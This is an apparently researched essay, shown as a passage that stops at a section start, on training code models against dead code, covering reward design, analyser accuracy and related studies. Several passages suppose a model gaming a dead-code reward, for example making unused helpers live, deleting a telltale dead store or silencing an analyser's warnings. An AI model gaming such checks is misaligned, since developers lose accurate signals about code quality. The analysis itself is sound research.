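# Should code-writing models be trained against dead and unreachable code?

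## Dead code, padding and training signals

Dead code is program text that never runs, or that computes something the program never uses. Software engineers have long complained about it because it makes programs harder to read and change. Language models that write code produce it too, usually along with other material the task did not call for. Padding is a broader term for any code in a model's output that the task did not need, whether or not it runs. Dead code is the part of padding that a machine can count fairly reliably, so the count could be used to train models to write less of it. Whether that would work depends on what the count leaves out and on how models respond to being trained on it.

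### Kinds of excess code

Unreachable code consists of statements that no execution can get to. The plainest case is a line after a return:

```python
return total
print("finished")
```

Unused code is a function, class or import that nothing in the program refers to. This function works, but if no other line calls it, the program would behave the same without it:

```python
def double(x):
    return 2 * x
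```

MITRE's *CWE-561*, the entry for dead code in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an example of two private methods that are called only by each other. Neither ever runs, but a simple search for methods without callers would miss both because each has a caller.

A dead store is a value that the program computes and saves but never reads. MITRE's *CWE-1164* gives a two-line example:

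```python
r = getName()
r = getNewBuffer(buf)
```

The second line overwrites the name before anything reads it. The call to `getName` might still be needed if it does more than return a name, which is one reason deleting dead stores automatically takes some care.

Inert code does run, and later code reads its result, but it changes nothing. Here the second line has no spaces left to remove:

```python
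name = name.strip()
name = name.strip()
```

Unrequested behaviour is code that changes what the program does in a way nobody asked for:

```python
if quantity < 0:
    quantity = 0
```

If the request did not mention negative quantities, these lines add a decision about how the product handles them. The decision may be sensible, but the person who asked for the code did not make it and was not told about it.

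Only unreachable code, unused code and dead stores are "dead" in the usual sense, and even that sense combines different meanings. Romano, Vendome and colleagues, in *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, point out that software engineers mostly mean code that is unused or unreachable, while compiler writers mean computations whose results are never used. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* covers all of these with one definition. In October 2026 MITRE added a note to its catalogue saying that people interpret the term in several ways, and said it would work on the ambiguity.

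The exception is MISRA C, a set of coding rules for the C language. As AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* explains, MISRA uses "dead code" for code that can run but has no effect. This includes dead stores and inert code but excludes unreachable code. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, describes how the standard for airborne software defines "dead code" narrowly and adds a broader class, "extraneous code", which was included by mistake and should be removed whether or not it can run. Extraneous code is about as close as an established standard comes to padding. Two tools that both report "dead code" may therefore flag different lines, and rewards built on them would penalise different things.

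The kinds outside the usual sense are not rare leftovers. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined successful solutions by coding agents (models that edit files and run commands by themselves) to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks. They undid each block of agent-written code in turn and reran the task's tests. For 3,559 blocks that the tests turned out not to need, they then compared the program with and without the block on fresh inputs, and compared both with the human developer's fix:

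- 44.6% of the blocks changed behaviour in a way the developer's fix did not, which makes them unrequested behaviour.
- 35.5% did the same as the developer's fix, so the tests had merely failed to cover them.
- 11.5% made no difference on any input tried.
- The remaining 8% or so gave mixed results or matched neither version.

Unreachable lines and dead stores make no difference when they go, so a block made up only of those would fall in the 11.5%. At least on these tasks, they look like a small part of the excess. (Unused helpers are harder to place, since a fresh input may call the helper directly.)

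### A 40-line example

The following invented module contains every kind at once. The request was for a function, `to_cents`, that turns a price string such as `"$1,234.50"` into whole cents, ignoring dollar signs, commas and spaces and rounding half a cent up. Ten lines are enough for that, but the module has forty, not counting blank lines. The letter at the end of each line marks the block it belongs to.

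```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP          # A
CENT = Decimal("0.01")                              # A

def format_cents(cents):                            # B
    sign = "-" if cents < 0 else ""                 # B
    cents = abs(cents)                              # B
    dollars = cents // 100                          # B
    rest = cents % 100                              # B
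    text = f"{dollars:,}.{rest:02d}"                # B
    text = sign + "$" + text                        # B
    return text                                     # B

def to_cents(text):                                 # A
    text = text.replace("$", "")                    # A
    text = text.replace(",", "")                    # A
    text = text.replace(" ", "")                    # A
    kept = []                                       # E
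    for char in text:                               # E
        if char not in "$, ":                       # E
            kept.append(char)                       # E
    text = "".join(kept)                            # E
    dots = 0                                        # F
    for char in text:                               # F
        if char == ".":                             # F
            dots += 1                               # F
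        elif char not in "0123456789":              # F
            return 0                                # F
    if dots > 1:                                    # F
        return 0                                    # F
    if text in ("", "."):                           # F
        return 0                                    # F
    amount = Decimal(text)                          # A
    amount = amount.quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP)   # A
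    tax_rate = Decimal("0.20")                      # D
    tax = amount * tax_rate                         # D
    total = amount + tax                            # D
    label = f"{total} with tax"                     # D
    cents = amount * 100                            # A
    return int(cents)                               # A
    if cents < 0:                                   # C
        cents = 0                                   # C
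    return cents                                    # C
```

| Block | Lines | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | the conversion itself | needed |
| B | 8 | a helper that turns cents back into a price; nothing calls it | unused code |
| C | 3 | a guard against negative amounts, after the return | unreachable code |
| D | 4 | a price with tax that nothing reads | dead store |
| E | 5 | a second removal of symbols that are already gone | inert code |
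| F | 10 | a return value of zero for malformed input | unrequested behaviour |

There are 15 dead lines, 5 inert, 10 unrequested and 10 needed. A perfect dead-code counter would therefore find 15 of the 30 lines of padding.

In D, only `label` is never read, but the other three lines are used only to compute it, so they count as dead too. E and the three `replace` lines in A do the same job, so either could be removed, but not both. A counts as the needed copy because it comes first and is shorter.

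Only block F could do damage. If someone types `"$19.9O"` with a letter O at the end, block A alone would stop with an error, but the full module returns zero and the item is free. F also treats a minus sign as malformed, so a refund of `"-$5.00"`, which A alone would convert correctly, also becomes zero. No dead-code tool would flag any of this, because every line of F can run and affects the output.

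### Why test rewards leave padding alone

A code model first learns to imitate a large body of existing text and code, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, and a harness runs each one against the task's tests and converts the result into a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) calls this a standard recipe. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that rewards from running the code remain the dominant type. The reward often depends only on whether the tests pass. In the coding-agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, a solution earns 1.0 if all the tests pass and 0.0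 otherwise, with nothing added for style or length.

Many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose the model writes four versions of `to_cents`. One is the ten-line block A alone, one is the full 40-line module, and two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two correct versions score equally far above the average, so training favours them equally. If all four versions pass, their rewards are identical and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, every answer's difference from the average is zero. The model then gets no signal from that task, however much the programs differ in length. Rewarding the share of tests passed, instead of all or nothing,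 would not help, since correct versions pass every test.

The incentive may even slightly favour keeping code. Deleting a line that turns out to matter takes the reward from 1 to 0, while leaving in a useless one doesn't change the reward. There is some pressure the other way, because a longer program has more places for a bug, and F would lose its reward on malformed input, but only if someone has written a test that expects an error there. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, also cites a finding that GRPO is itself biased towards longer responses, especially wrong ones, although nobody had directly studied the effect on code quality.

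Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, argue that test-based rewards contain no notion of software quality. In their example, a model trained without a quality reward begins its solution with `import math` and never uses it, while the solution from a model trained with a quality reward omits the line. One pair of programs proves little, but it illustrates a kind of difference that tests cannot detect.

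### Proxies and what people do with them

The obvious remedy is to measure padding and use that measure in training. Any such measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what we care about. Tests are already proxies. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group behind the Qwen models, argues that every check on a coding agent is "only a proxy for human intent", because people cannot fully state in advance what they want. A count of dead lines is also a proxy for code that the task did not need.

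The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A proxy tracks the real goal only under the conditions in which someone checked that it did, and optimising the proxy changes those conditions. In the example module, adding the line `print(format_cents(int(cents)))` just above `return int(cents)` would make block B live. The dead-line count would drop from 15 to 7, but the program would be one line longer and would print unrequested prices.

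How much this matters depends on how the number is used. It matters least in evaluation, where someone computes it for finished models and reports it. Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the share of needed code alongside the share of tasks solved. They have a decent case, because the two were essentially unrelated on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but the Gemini model left about 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task. Training doesn't directly optimize a number used this way, so there would be pressure to improve it only if developers began to compete on it.

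A measure can also be used to filter training data or candidate answers. For training data, Goel and colleagues suggest stripping unneeded blocks out of recorded solutions before a model learns from them. For candidate answers, a system can sample several programs and deliver the one that scores best, which is known as best-of-n. Kadam tested best-of-n with a ranking that relied heavily on a code analyser. With equal numbers of model calls, it matched or beat techniques such as quality prompts and self-revision in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking did not optimise. A filter can only choose among programs the model already writes, which limits how far a bad measure can be exploited but doesn't remove the problem. On both Gemma models in Kadam's tests, drawing more samples lowered the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests.

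The strongest use of a dead-code measure is as a training reward. Robeyns and Aitchison reward a quality score that includes unused functions, variables and imports, and *Option-GRPO* (2026) adds a small bonus for code without redundancy. Here the model changes in response to the measure, so training can find and reinforce any easy way of raising the score. An analyser that reliably flags blocks B, C and D, and never flags a needed line, would be good enough for evaluation. Used as a reward, it would encourage the model to delete those blocks, as intended, but it would give the same reward for turning them into code like E and F.

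## The harm dead code does and how much of it models write

A penalty on dead code is only worth its side effects if dead code does harm and models write a fair amount of it. There is reasonable evidence of harm, at least for unused functions in programs the reader doesn't know well. The amount is harder to estimate, because studies of model-written code mostly count something else, such as duplicated lines or functions that reviewers deleted. These studies support penalising padding in general more than penalising dead code in particular.

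### Harm to readers and maintainers

Suppose a shop asks a developer to change how it displays prices. She searches the code for "format", finds `format_cents` (block B of the example module), edits it, and then has to work out why nothing on the site has changed. Romano and colleagues describe the same problem in LaTeXDraw, an open-source drawing program. Its class for dots has two methods for rescaling a dot that the program can never run. The methods are also wrong, because they move the dot instead of resizing it. A developer who noticed that they were dead and added calls to them would then have to fix that bug.

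The six software professionals whom Romano and colleagues interviewed agreed that dead code makes programs harder to understand and change, but they wrote it anyway. One had just added code for the following year's televisions, and another kept old versions of functions in case they became useful. They removed dead code when this was easy and safe, and otherwise left it or marked it with a comment. Project managers advised against touching dead code in software inherited from another company, because a customer might ask why someone had broken code that worked. The hope of using dead code later seems mostly misplaced. In a follow-up study of Java desktop applications, Romano (2023) concluded that developers rarely revive it and that it survives for a long time.

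The same team ran four experiments with 83 students. In each, one group worked on an original Java program and the other on a version without its dead methods and classes. Three of the experiments tested understanding by asking students five open questions about a program they had not seen. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, taking off marks for wrong or missing answers.

| Students | Program | Lines removed as dead | Score without dead code | Score with dead code |
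|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 undergraduates | LaTazza, which manages coffee sales | 213 of 1,291 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 19 graduates | aTunes, a media player | 1,874 of 42,357 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 11 of both kinds | aTunes | 1,874 of 42,357 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Over all three, the average was 0.75 without dead code and 0.60 with it. The groups with dead code finished slightly sooner, though not significantly so, which suggests that the dead code misled people more than it slowed them down.

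These gaps are probably larger than ordinary work would produce, because the researchers chose questions related to the dead code. In aTunes, dead code made up only about 4% of the lines, so most questions about that program would not involve it.

The evidence on changing code is weaker. After answering their questions, the 47 undergraduates made five changes to LaTazza, which they now knew fairly well. The two groups got 54% and 53% of the changes right, in about the same time. Students edited dead code 14 times, and in 10 of those cases they didn't produce a correct solution. In the fourth experiment, six people who had never seen LaTeXDraw made changes to it, three with the dead code and three without. The group without it got 42% of the changes right and the other group 33%, but six people are far too few to conclude much from that. More tellingly, two of the three people with dead code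 responded to the same change request by editing only a dead method.

All of this evidence concerns whole methods and classes. We can infer little from it about lines after a return or dead stores, like blocks C and D, where a reader can often see the problem without leaving the function.

In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, Eder, Junker and colleagues (2012) recorded which methods ran in a damage-prediction system at the reinsurer Munich Re over about two years, and which methods its maintainers changed. A quarter of the methods never ran, but they received only 7.6% of the changes. The researchers reviewed 27 of the changed but unused methods with a developer and found that nine were unnecessary and four more were no longer where they had been. Counting the work on all 13 as wasted, they estimated that 3.6% of maintenance was needless, and concluded that unused code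 was not a severe problem in this system.

With 27 cases, the true share could easily be from 2% to 5%. "Unused" here also includes handlers for errors that never occurred, which are not dead code. But most of the developers had worked on the system from the beginning, and the researchers expected more waste where developers change more often. Coding agents are more like newcomers, since they often start a task with no memory of the codebase.

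### Dead code as a sign of other bugs

Some of the methods at Munich Re turned out to be unused by mistake. One was meant to check data before it went into the database. The method itself was fine, but nothing called it, so users could save inconsistent records.

Xie and Engler (2002), in *Using Redundancies to Find Errors*, argued that programmers generally write code to do something useful, so an operation with no effect suggests that somebody was confused. They ran four checkers on about 1.6 million lines of the Linux operating system, looking for operations that change nothing (such as assigning a variable to itself), values that nothing reads, code that cannot run, and conditions that always give the same result. They judged 66 of the 92 dead-code reports they classified to be bugs. They also judged 129 of 155 reports of unread values to be bugs, but left another 1,840 uninspected.

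One of these bugs was in a networking function that should have told its caller to try again after an interruption. Simplified, it looked like this:

```c
if (interrupted) {
    err = TRY_AGAIN;
    break;
}
/* ... */
return 0;
```

Nothing reads `err`, so the assignment is a dead store. The actual fault is in the last line, which reports success whatever happened.

This is a problem for penalising dead stores, because a model could lower the count by deleting the assignment, which would leave the bug in place and remove the only visible sign of it. The same could happen in the example module. Suppose the request had asked for negative amounts to become zero, and the model had written only blocks A and C. The guard in C would then be necessary code in the wrong place. Moving it above the return or deleting it would lower the dead-code count equally, and only a test with a negative price would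 distinguish the two changes.

Xie and Engler also asked whether redundant code predicts errors elsewhere in the same file, even when it is harmless itself. They already had a list of more than 1,800 serious bugs in Linux, such as deadlocks and uses of freed memory, spread over 551 of 2,055 files. Among files with at least one redundancy, 39% contained a serious bug, compared with 16% of the rest. For dead code alone the figure was about half. (The paper gives two different counts, 133 of 268 files and 30 of 56, but the shares are similar.)

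The association is strong, but part of it may come from file length. A long file has more room for both redundancies and bugs, and the analysis does not adjust for this. It is also unclear how far the result applies to code written by language models. Xie and Engler attribute the association to confused programmers, who make several mistakes at once. A model might repeat a check out of habit in code that is otherwise correct, in which case the redundancy would be clutter but would not predict bugs.

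### What studies of model-written code count

In *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) read 492 short Python programs written by three small open models and labelled the faults in each. They found some "inefficiency" in about 90% of the programs, a figure that other papers have repeated. But they counted anything that lowers quality as an inefficiency, and very little of what they found was padding. The largest group, at 68.5% of programs, had faulty logic. Several programs consisted of a placeholder or a hard-coded value, which left almost no room for padding.

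The categories closest to padding are much smaller, and a program could fall into more than one:

- 2.4% had unnecessary steps, which contribute nothing to the output. Dead stores and inert code would both go here.
- 5.3% repeated a step whose result they could have saved.
- 2.4% had duplicated blocks of code.
- 17.5% had an unnecessary `else`, usually after a branch that had already returned.

None of the categories covers dead code. The 58 practitioners and researchers who answered a survey about the categories also rated the importance of fixing the most common item, an unnecessary `else`, at only 2.6 out of 5. All three models are now old and had fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the tasks asked for single functions, which give a model fewer chances to write unused helpers than a real project does.

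*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on longer programs. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. The 15 models include OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. None solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

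They measured two kinds of decline. The first, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that exists only to be used once:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a pattern or duplicate other lines}}{\text{all lines}}$$

The second, erosion, concerns how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of branches in a function plus one, and the number of source lines (SLOC). Each function gets a "mass", and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10:

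$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } CC > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Erosion and verbosity are useful measures of untidy code, but neither measures dead code. In the example module, `to_cents` has a complexity of 9 and `format_cents` has 2, so erosion is zero, as it would be for the ten-line version. If the model added two more checks of two lines each, `to_cents` would reach 11 and erosion would rise to 0.92. Deleting the unused `format_cents` would then worsen the score to 1.00, because its small mass would drop out of the total. Similarly, an unused function that matches no pattern and duplicates nothing improves the verbosity score, because it adds to "all lines".

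The agents did much worse than people on both measures. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 across 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the repositories. Only 18 of the repositories were above the agents' average verbosity. Agents' code also got worse over time, with erosion rising in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Almost all of the growth in verbosity was duplication, which rose by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of matches to the wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%.

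The comparison is probably biased somewhat in favor of the humans. Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of their patterns after looking at agents' code, so the patterns detect agents' bad habits better than people's. The paper also reports that agents' verbosity grows about seven times as fast as humans', but this compares stages that always add a feature with commits that might change almost anything. Still, it is hard to attribute the twofold gap at the end to these problems alone, especially when so few repositories reach the agents' average.

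Newer models are not always less verbose. OpenAI's verbosity score fell from 0.50 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.32 with GPT 5.5, while Anthropic's rose from 0.43 with Opus 4.5 to 0.48 with Opus 4.7. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are better evidence that verbosity varies between models than of how verbose current models are.

Asking for cleaner code helps. When the prompt listed wasteful patterns to avoid, GPT 5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed only 18 of the 196 stages instead of 29. GPT 5.3 Codex's verbosity fell by a similar amount without it passing fewer stages, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated from stage to stage.

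The paper also contains some evidence on whether untidy code makes the agent's next stage harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next stage (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). This doesn't prove that length causes trouble, because later stages tend to be both longer and more expensive for other reasons. Still, anyone proposing a more elaborate measure as a reward should check that it predicts these outcomes better than line count does.

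### What reviewers delete and reject

Another approach is to look at what people remove. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) followed 12,343 functions that coding agents had added to Python projects in pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can review before merging. Only 323 of the functions (2.6%) disappeared before the merge. Three quarters of the pull requests were merged without revision, and in the rest, 9.9% of the functions disappeared.

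Neither figure measures padding accurately. Someone may delete a useful function because the requirements changed, and reviewers may miss a useless one. The study also leaves out pull requests that maintainers rejected. Because most pull requests are merged without revision, missed padding seems the bigger problem, so the 2.6% figure, though small, is more likely to be too low than too high. Orlanski and colleagues cite this paper, among others, for the claim that reviewers "routinely strip" unnecessary methods from agents' code, but that claim is stronger than this paper supports.

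Watanabe and colleagues then tested whether a program could predict the deletions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the text of each function, identified only 2.6% of those that people deleted individually. In one case it predicted that a function would survive because it had type hints, clear names and careful copying of its input. The researchers think the model confused tidy code with needed code. That fits the example, but the test was also unfair to GPT-4o, because the input included no other part of the project to show whether anything called the function.

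A simpler statistical model, using features such as length and the number of words in the function's name, flagged 82.5% of the functions that were deleted, but about 19 of every 20 functions it flagged were not deleted. Using it as a reward would mostly teach a code model to choose shorter names.

Reviewers reject whole contributions much more often than they trim them. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the agent-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 contributions for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

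METR's result is strong evidence that passing tests isn't enough, but weak evidence about bloated code. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors, where the solution passed the tests but did not fix the underlying problem. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

None of these studies directly counts the dead lines in a current model's output. The closest evidence is Goel and colleagues' removal tests, which suggest that penalizing dead code alone would remove only a small part of the excess.

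### Why models pad

One possible explanation is that models imitate the code they learned from, which has plenty of dead code to imitate. Romano and colleagues found dead methods in 32 of 35 open-source Java applications, where they made up 16% of methods on average. But imitation alone should make agents' code about as verbose as people's, and in SlopCodeBench it is more than twice as verbose. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that mixing ordinary prose into the training data makes code less maintainable, because the one model they describe as trained only on code had the fewest maintainability problems. This is weak evidence, since they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways.

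Another explanation is that agents patch the code they are given. In SlopCodeBench, the agent starts each stage with only the existing code, not the earlier conversation. In one problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage the function had 240 lines, with a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. This example fits the finding that verbosity grows through duplication, and the explanation is the best-supported account of how agents' programs become bloated. It explains dead code less well, and because every run started each stage afresh, the benchmark has no comparison with agents that remember their earlier work.

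Rewards based on tests let padding survive training, but they do not explain why a model writes it in the first place. Models may add extra checks because these are a sensible hedge when the tests are hidden. For example, a model that cannot ask whether prices might be malformed may add something like block F just in case. This explanation is plausible and fits the large share of unrequested behaviour in Goel and colleagues' results, but they did not test whether hedging was the cause.

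The remaining explanation is length bias in reward models. Besides training chat models on tests, developers often train them with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, partly because people do. If the same happens with code, an extra helper or another round of validation could look thorough and earn a higher score. GPT-4o's approval of a function that reviewers deleted suggests how this might work, but GPT-4o was acting as a judge rather than a reward model, and it responded more to tidiness than to length.

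Length bias is a reasonable guess at why models write unneeded code, but there is little direct evidence for it. It also cannot affect a training stage where only tests decide the reward, although a habit learned in another stage could persist through it. GRPO has a separate bias towards long answers, which comes from the training method and not from a reward model. A developer could test the length-bias explanation fairly easily by giving the same coding tasks to a model before and after preference training and counting the unneeded code in the solutions that pass. If the amount hardly changed, the reward model would probably not be the cause.

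## Measuring the share of code that can be reached

Counting unneeded code takes a tool that decides which lines are unneeded, and the easiest part to automate is code that cannot run. The usual measure is the reachable-code ratio:

$$\text{Reachable-code ratio} = \frac{\text{lines reachable from the entry points}}{\text{all lines}}$$

In small, self-contained programs the ratio is easy to compute and should nearly always be right. In larger projects it can be badly wrong, mostly because analysers miss calls and then report working code as dead.

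### Computing the ratio

1. List the entry points, which are the places where execution can start. In the example module these are `to_cents`, because that is what the request asked for, and the import and `CENT` lines, which Python runs when it loads the module.
2. Build the call graph, which has a node for each function and an arrow to every function it may call. `to_cents` calls only library functions. No arrow leads to `format_cents`, so the eight lines of block B are unreachable.
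3. Build a control-flow graph for each function, with arrows from each piece of code to whatever can run next. An `if` has two arrows leading out, while a `return` leads only to the function's exit. Nothing leads to the `if` below `return int(cents)`, so the three lines of block C are unreachable too.
4. Start at the entry points, follow the arrows in both kinds of graph, mark every line on the way, and count.

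This marks 29 of the 40 lines, a ratio of 72.5%. (Python does execute the line `def format_cents(cents):` on loading, but it makes more sense to count that line with the function's body.)

Following arrows from an entry point also correctly counts the two methods in MITRE's example, which call only each other, as unreachable, since no arrow leads into the pair from outside.

The ratio misses blocks D, E and F because every line in them can run. It doesn't measure whether stored values are ever used, so it can't detect the dead stores in D. If the model deleted B and C, it would score 100%, although 19 of the remaining 29 lines would still be padding.

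### Why no analyser is always right

Consider a program that runs some other program and then prints a message:

```python
run(program)
print("finished")
```

The second line is reachable only if `program` eventually finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a line is reachable could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tool predicted. Call graphs have the same problem. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* that computing the true set of possible calls for an arbitrary program is undecidable.

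Every analyser sometimes has to approximate, and it can err in two directions. Over-approximation treats too much code as reachable. *NoCFG* (2021), which presents a call-graph tool, notes that a graph in which every function calls every other would never miss a call. However, no function would appear unused in such a graph. Under-approximation misses real calls, so live code looks dead.

Most tools over-approximate in some ways and miss calls in others. PyCG, a call-graph builder for Python by Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), over-approximates by assuming that both branches of every `if` can run. It misses calls because it ignores code that a program builds as text and runs with `eval`, and because it doesn't model `getattr`, which looks up a method by name.

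If the analyser over-approximates what can be reached, the penalty misses some dead code, which makes it less useful but does little harm. If the analyser under-approximates, the penalty penalises code that the program needs. A model could respond by deleting that code, if no test covers it, or by avoiding the constructs that the analyser can't follow. The second response is realistic. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) gave a coding agent reports on calls that Java analysers had missed, and the agent rewrote 30 of 47 such places so that the tools could follow them, without breaking the programs. Such changes would sometimes be an improvement, since people also find direct calls easier to follow, but a model shouldn't avoid a plug-in system that a project needs just because the analyser can't follow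 it.

### How accurate call graphs are

A call graph's precision is the share of its calls that are real, and its recall is the share of real calls that it includes. Low recall is the worse problem here because missed calls make live code look dead.

Salis and colleagues tested PyCG on five small Python projects. One of the researchers had drawn the projects' call graphs by hand, which took about ten hours each. PyCG's average precision was 99.2% and its average recall was 69.9%. *NoCFG* reports about 90% precision and 89% recall on a different set of five projects, measured against the calls made when the projects' tests ran.

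Chakraborty and colleagues measured whether the analysis marked the right functions as reachable, which is closer to dead-code detection. They ran two variants of one algorithm on ten JavaScript versions of a to-do list application. The optimistic variant tracks functions that the program passes around as values, and the pessimistic one mostly doesn't.

| Tool | Language | What counts | Precision | Recall |
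|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | Python | calls | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| NoCFG | Python | calls | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Optimistic variant | JavaScript | reachable functions | 51.9% | 80.9% |
| Pessimistic variant | JavaScript | reachable functions | 53.0% | 43.2% |

Even the better JavaScript variant would have reported as dead about a fifth of the functions that ran. After the researchers fixed some gaps in the tool, 70% of the calls that this variant still missed used property names computed while the program runs, as in `handlers["on" + event]()`.

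A recall of 70% for calls can mean a much lower recall for reachable code, because missed calls compound. If the analysis misses the only call to a function, that function looks dead, and so does everything that only it calls. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that its own tool's recall was 0.82 in one setting but 0.66 in another. PyCG's recall fell from 0.76, with every function as an entry point, to 0.61 along chains of calls from the application's own entry functions.

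In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs and found that most of the functions that Joern, a code-analysis tool, had marked unreachable did run. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern's graph reached only 11 of 134 functions, but 113 of the other 123 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 "unreachable" functions ran. Counted by function, Joern's graph would put asciinema's reachable-code ratio at 8%, when the true figure is at least 92%.

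Four missing calls caused 50 of the 113 errors in asciinema. Most of the code Joern could not follow was ordinary Python, such as `with` blocks, properties (which run a method when the program reads what looks like a variable) and methods of objects stored in attributes. In Sublist3r, most of the missed calls came from a main function that puts classes in a list and creates an object from each one.

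The researchers picked these two programs because Joern disagreed with the hand-drawn graphs, so Joern's error rate is probably lower on most programs. The hand-drawn graphs, which come from the PyCG benchmark, were also unreliable. In asciinema, 66 of the 123 functions were also unreachable in the hand-drawn graph, yet 57 of those ran. Part of the gap may exist because the benchmark doesn't count property reads and `with` blocks as calls. Still, PyCG's 69.9% recall, which Salis and colleagues measured against these graphs, may be too high.

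Newer Python tools show little sign of having solved this. *CPyGraph* (2026) describes an analyser that ties with PyCG on 112 tiny test programs, missing no calls in 103 of them.

These studies all concern whole projects. Many training tasks ask for a single function in a single file, where the entry point is known and few calls are indirect. Reachability analysis should be close to exact for those tasks, though none of the studies measured this.

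### What dead-code tools flag and miss

Many dead-code tools don't build a call graph at all. Vulture, a dead-code finder for Python, lists every name that the code defines and every name that it uses, and reports the names that appear only in the first list. It also looks for code after a `return` and for conditions that can never be true. Its documentation, PyPI's *Vulture* page, assigns each kind of finding a confidence: 100% for unreachable code, 90% for unused imports and 60% for unused functions, classes and variables. By those rules, it would report four things in the example module:

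- `format_cents` is an unused function (60%).
- `to_cents` is an unused function (60%).
- `label` is an unused variable (60%).
- The code after `return int(cents)` is unreachable (100%).

The second finding is wrong because `to_cents` is called from another file, which Vulture didn't scan. The third is a line of block D, which reachability analysis misses. Deleting that line leaves `total` unused, deleting `total` leaves `tax` unused, and deleting `tax` leaves `tax_rate` unused, so clearing block D takes four runs of Vulture. A conservative reward could count only findings with 100% confidence, but it would then detect just 3 of the 15 dead lines.

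Matching names causes other errors too. Vulture misses an unused variable called `label` if any other scanned file reads a variable with that name. It also wrongly reports a method as unused if the program finds it only through `getattr`. Vulture's documentation suggests replacing `if False:` with `debug = False` and `if debug:`, which silences the warning but leaves the code unreachable. That is harmless advice for a person tidying a project, but some training rewards already include Vulture's warnings, and a model could learn to silence them the same way.

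*DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 62 kinds of unreachable code. Vulture and PyCharm, a popular Python editor, each found one kind. IntelliJ IDEA, an editor for Java, found 18. But most of these kinds are traps that nobody would write by accident, such as a branch that runs only if a number is smaller than itself rounded down. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary unreachable code the tools miss.

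### What compilers fail to remove

Compilers also remove dead code to make programs smaller and faster. Because removing live code would break a program, they keep any code that might be live, so the amount they remove is a fairly safe lower bound on the amount that is dead.

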